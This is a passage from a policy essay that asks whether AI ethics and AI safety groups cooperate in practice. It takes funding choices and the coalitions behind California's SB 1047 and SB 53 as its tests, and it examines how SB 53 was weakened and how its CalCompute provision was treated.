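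Budgets can show whether people will give something up for a shared agenda. Total spending on ethics and safety could rise simply because AI attracts more money, so a better sign would be a funder paying for work outside its usual area. For example, a foundation known for its work on extinction risk might pay for audits of benefit systems, or a labour-rights foundation might pay for tests of deception by AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that money and lobbying may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields.

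Finally, the fields could back the same bill. A bill tests their agreement harder than a declaration does, because it has definitions, penalties and opponents. Supporting it also takes time and political favours that a group could have used for something else.

### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, was much narrower than some of the concerns its supporters raised. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened with a letter in which AI company employees warned of inequality, manipulation and loss of control. But the June version dealt only with "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk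 of such harm, and required independent audits from 2028.

Opposition to the bill extended beyond business. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill, reported objections from a senior Democrat in Congress and from academic AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. An academic could accept the danger and still oppose the bill, so these objections are evidence of disagreement about the remedy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

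Its successor, SB 53, became California's 2025 frontier AI law and provides a better record of who will work together. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported support from "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups" and from Anthropic. The committee's July analysis listed some of these groups, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Oakland Privacy as a supporter of an earlier version.

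| Position on SB 53 | Organisations named in the committee analyses |
|---|---|
| Sponsors | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action |
| Supporters | Anthropic, TechEquity Action, Secure AI Future, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy (earlier version) |
| Opposed unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce, Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet |
| Opposed | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress |

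The sponsors emphasised different benefits, which makes this an incompletely theorized agreement in practice. Encode AI (2025) praised a "trust-but-verify" approach to powerful models. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) begins with CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, startups and public institutions. The coalition also shaped the group that would design CalCompute. The group's 14 members were to include three representatives of labour organisations, three ethicists or consumer and public-interest advocates, four technical experts and four people from universities and laboratories.

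SB 53 therefore partly passes the test. Organisations concerned with privacy, children and economic fairness supported a law whose safety rules are about catastrophes. Their support is hard to dismiss as mere words, although CalCompute gave some of them a separate reason to back the law.

But the bill they supported became steadily weaker. Besides dropping compulsory audits, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee's list of concessions to opponents. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the strictest duties. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. The committee also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments,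 so some of the recorded support may be for an earlier, stronger version.

CalCompute, a promise that had helped to unite the coalition, had no guaranteed money either. Work on its design could begin only if legislators approved funding.

The record also fits poorly with the theory that companies talk about catastrophe to get convenient laws. If the theory were right, we would expect the industry to welcome a law like SB 53, which focuses on extreme events. Yet trade associations fought it, even though the committee called its approach "very light-touch". Anthropic may have supported the bill out of conviction or because it preferred mild rules to strict ones, and its position on one bill isn't enough to tell which.

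These lists contain advocacy groups and companies, so they show little about research fields. A union isn't a group of economists, for example, and a privacy organisation doesn't represent everyone who studies AI ethics. The lists also show only that groups concerned with present-day harms supported a law about catastrophes. A bill on biased hiring software, with no clause about catastrophe and no public computing service, would test whether safety groups return that support. If they worked as hard on that bill as on SB 53, they would show that they care about biased hiring itself as well as the alliance.
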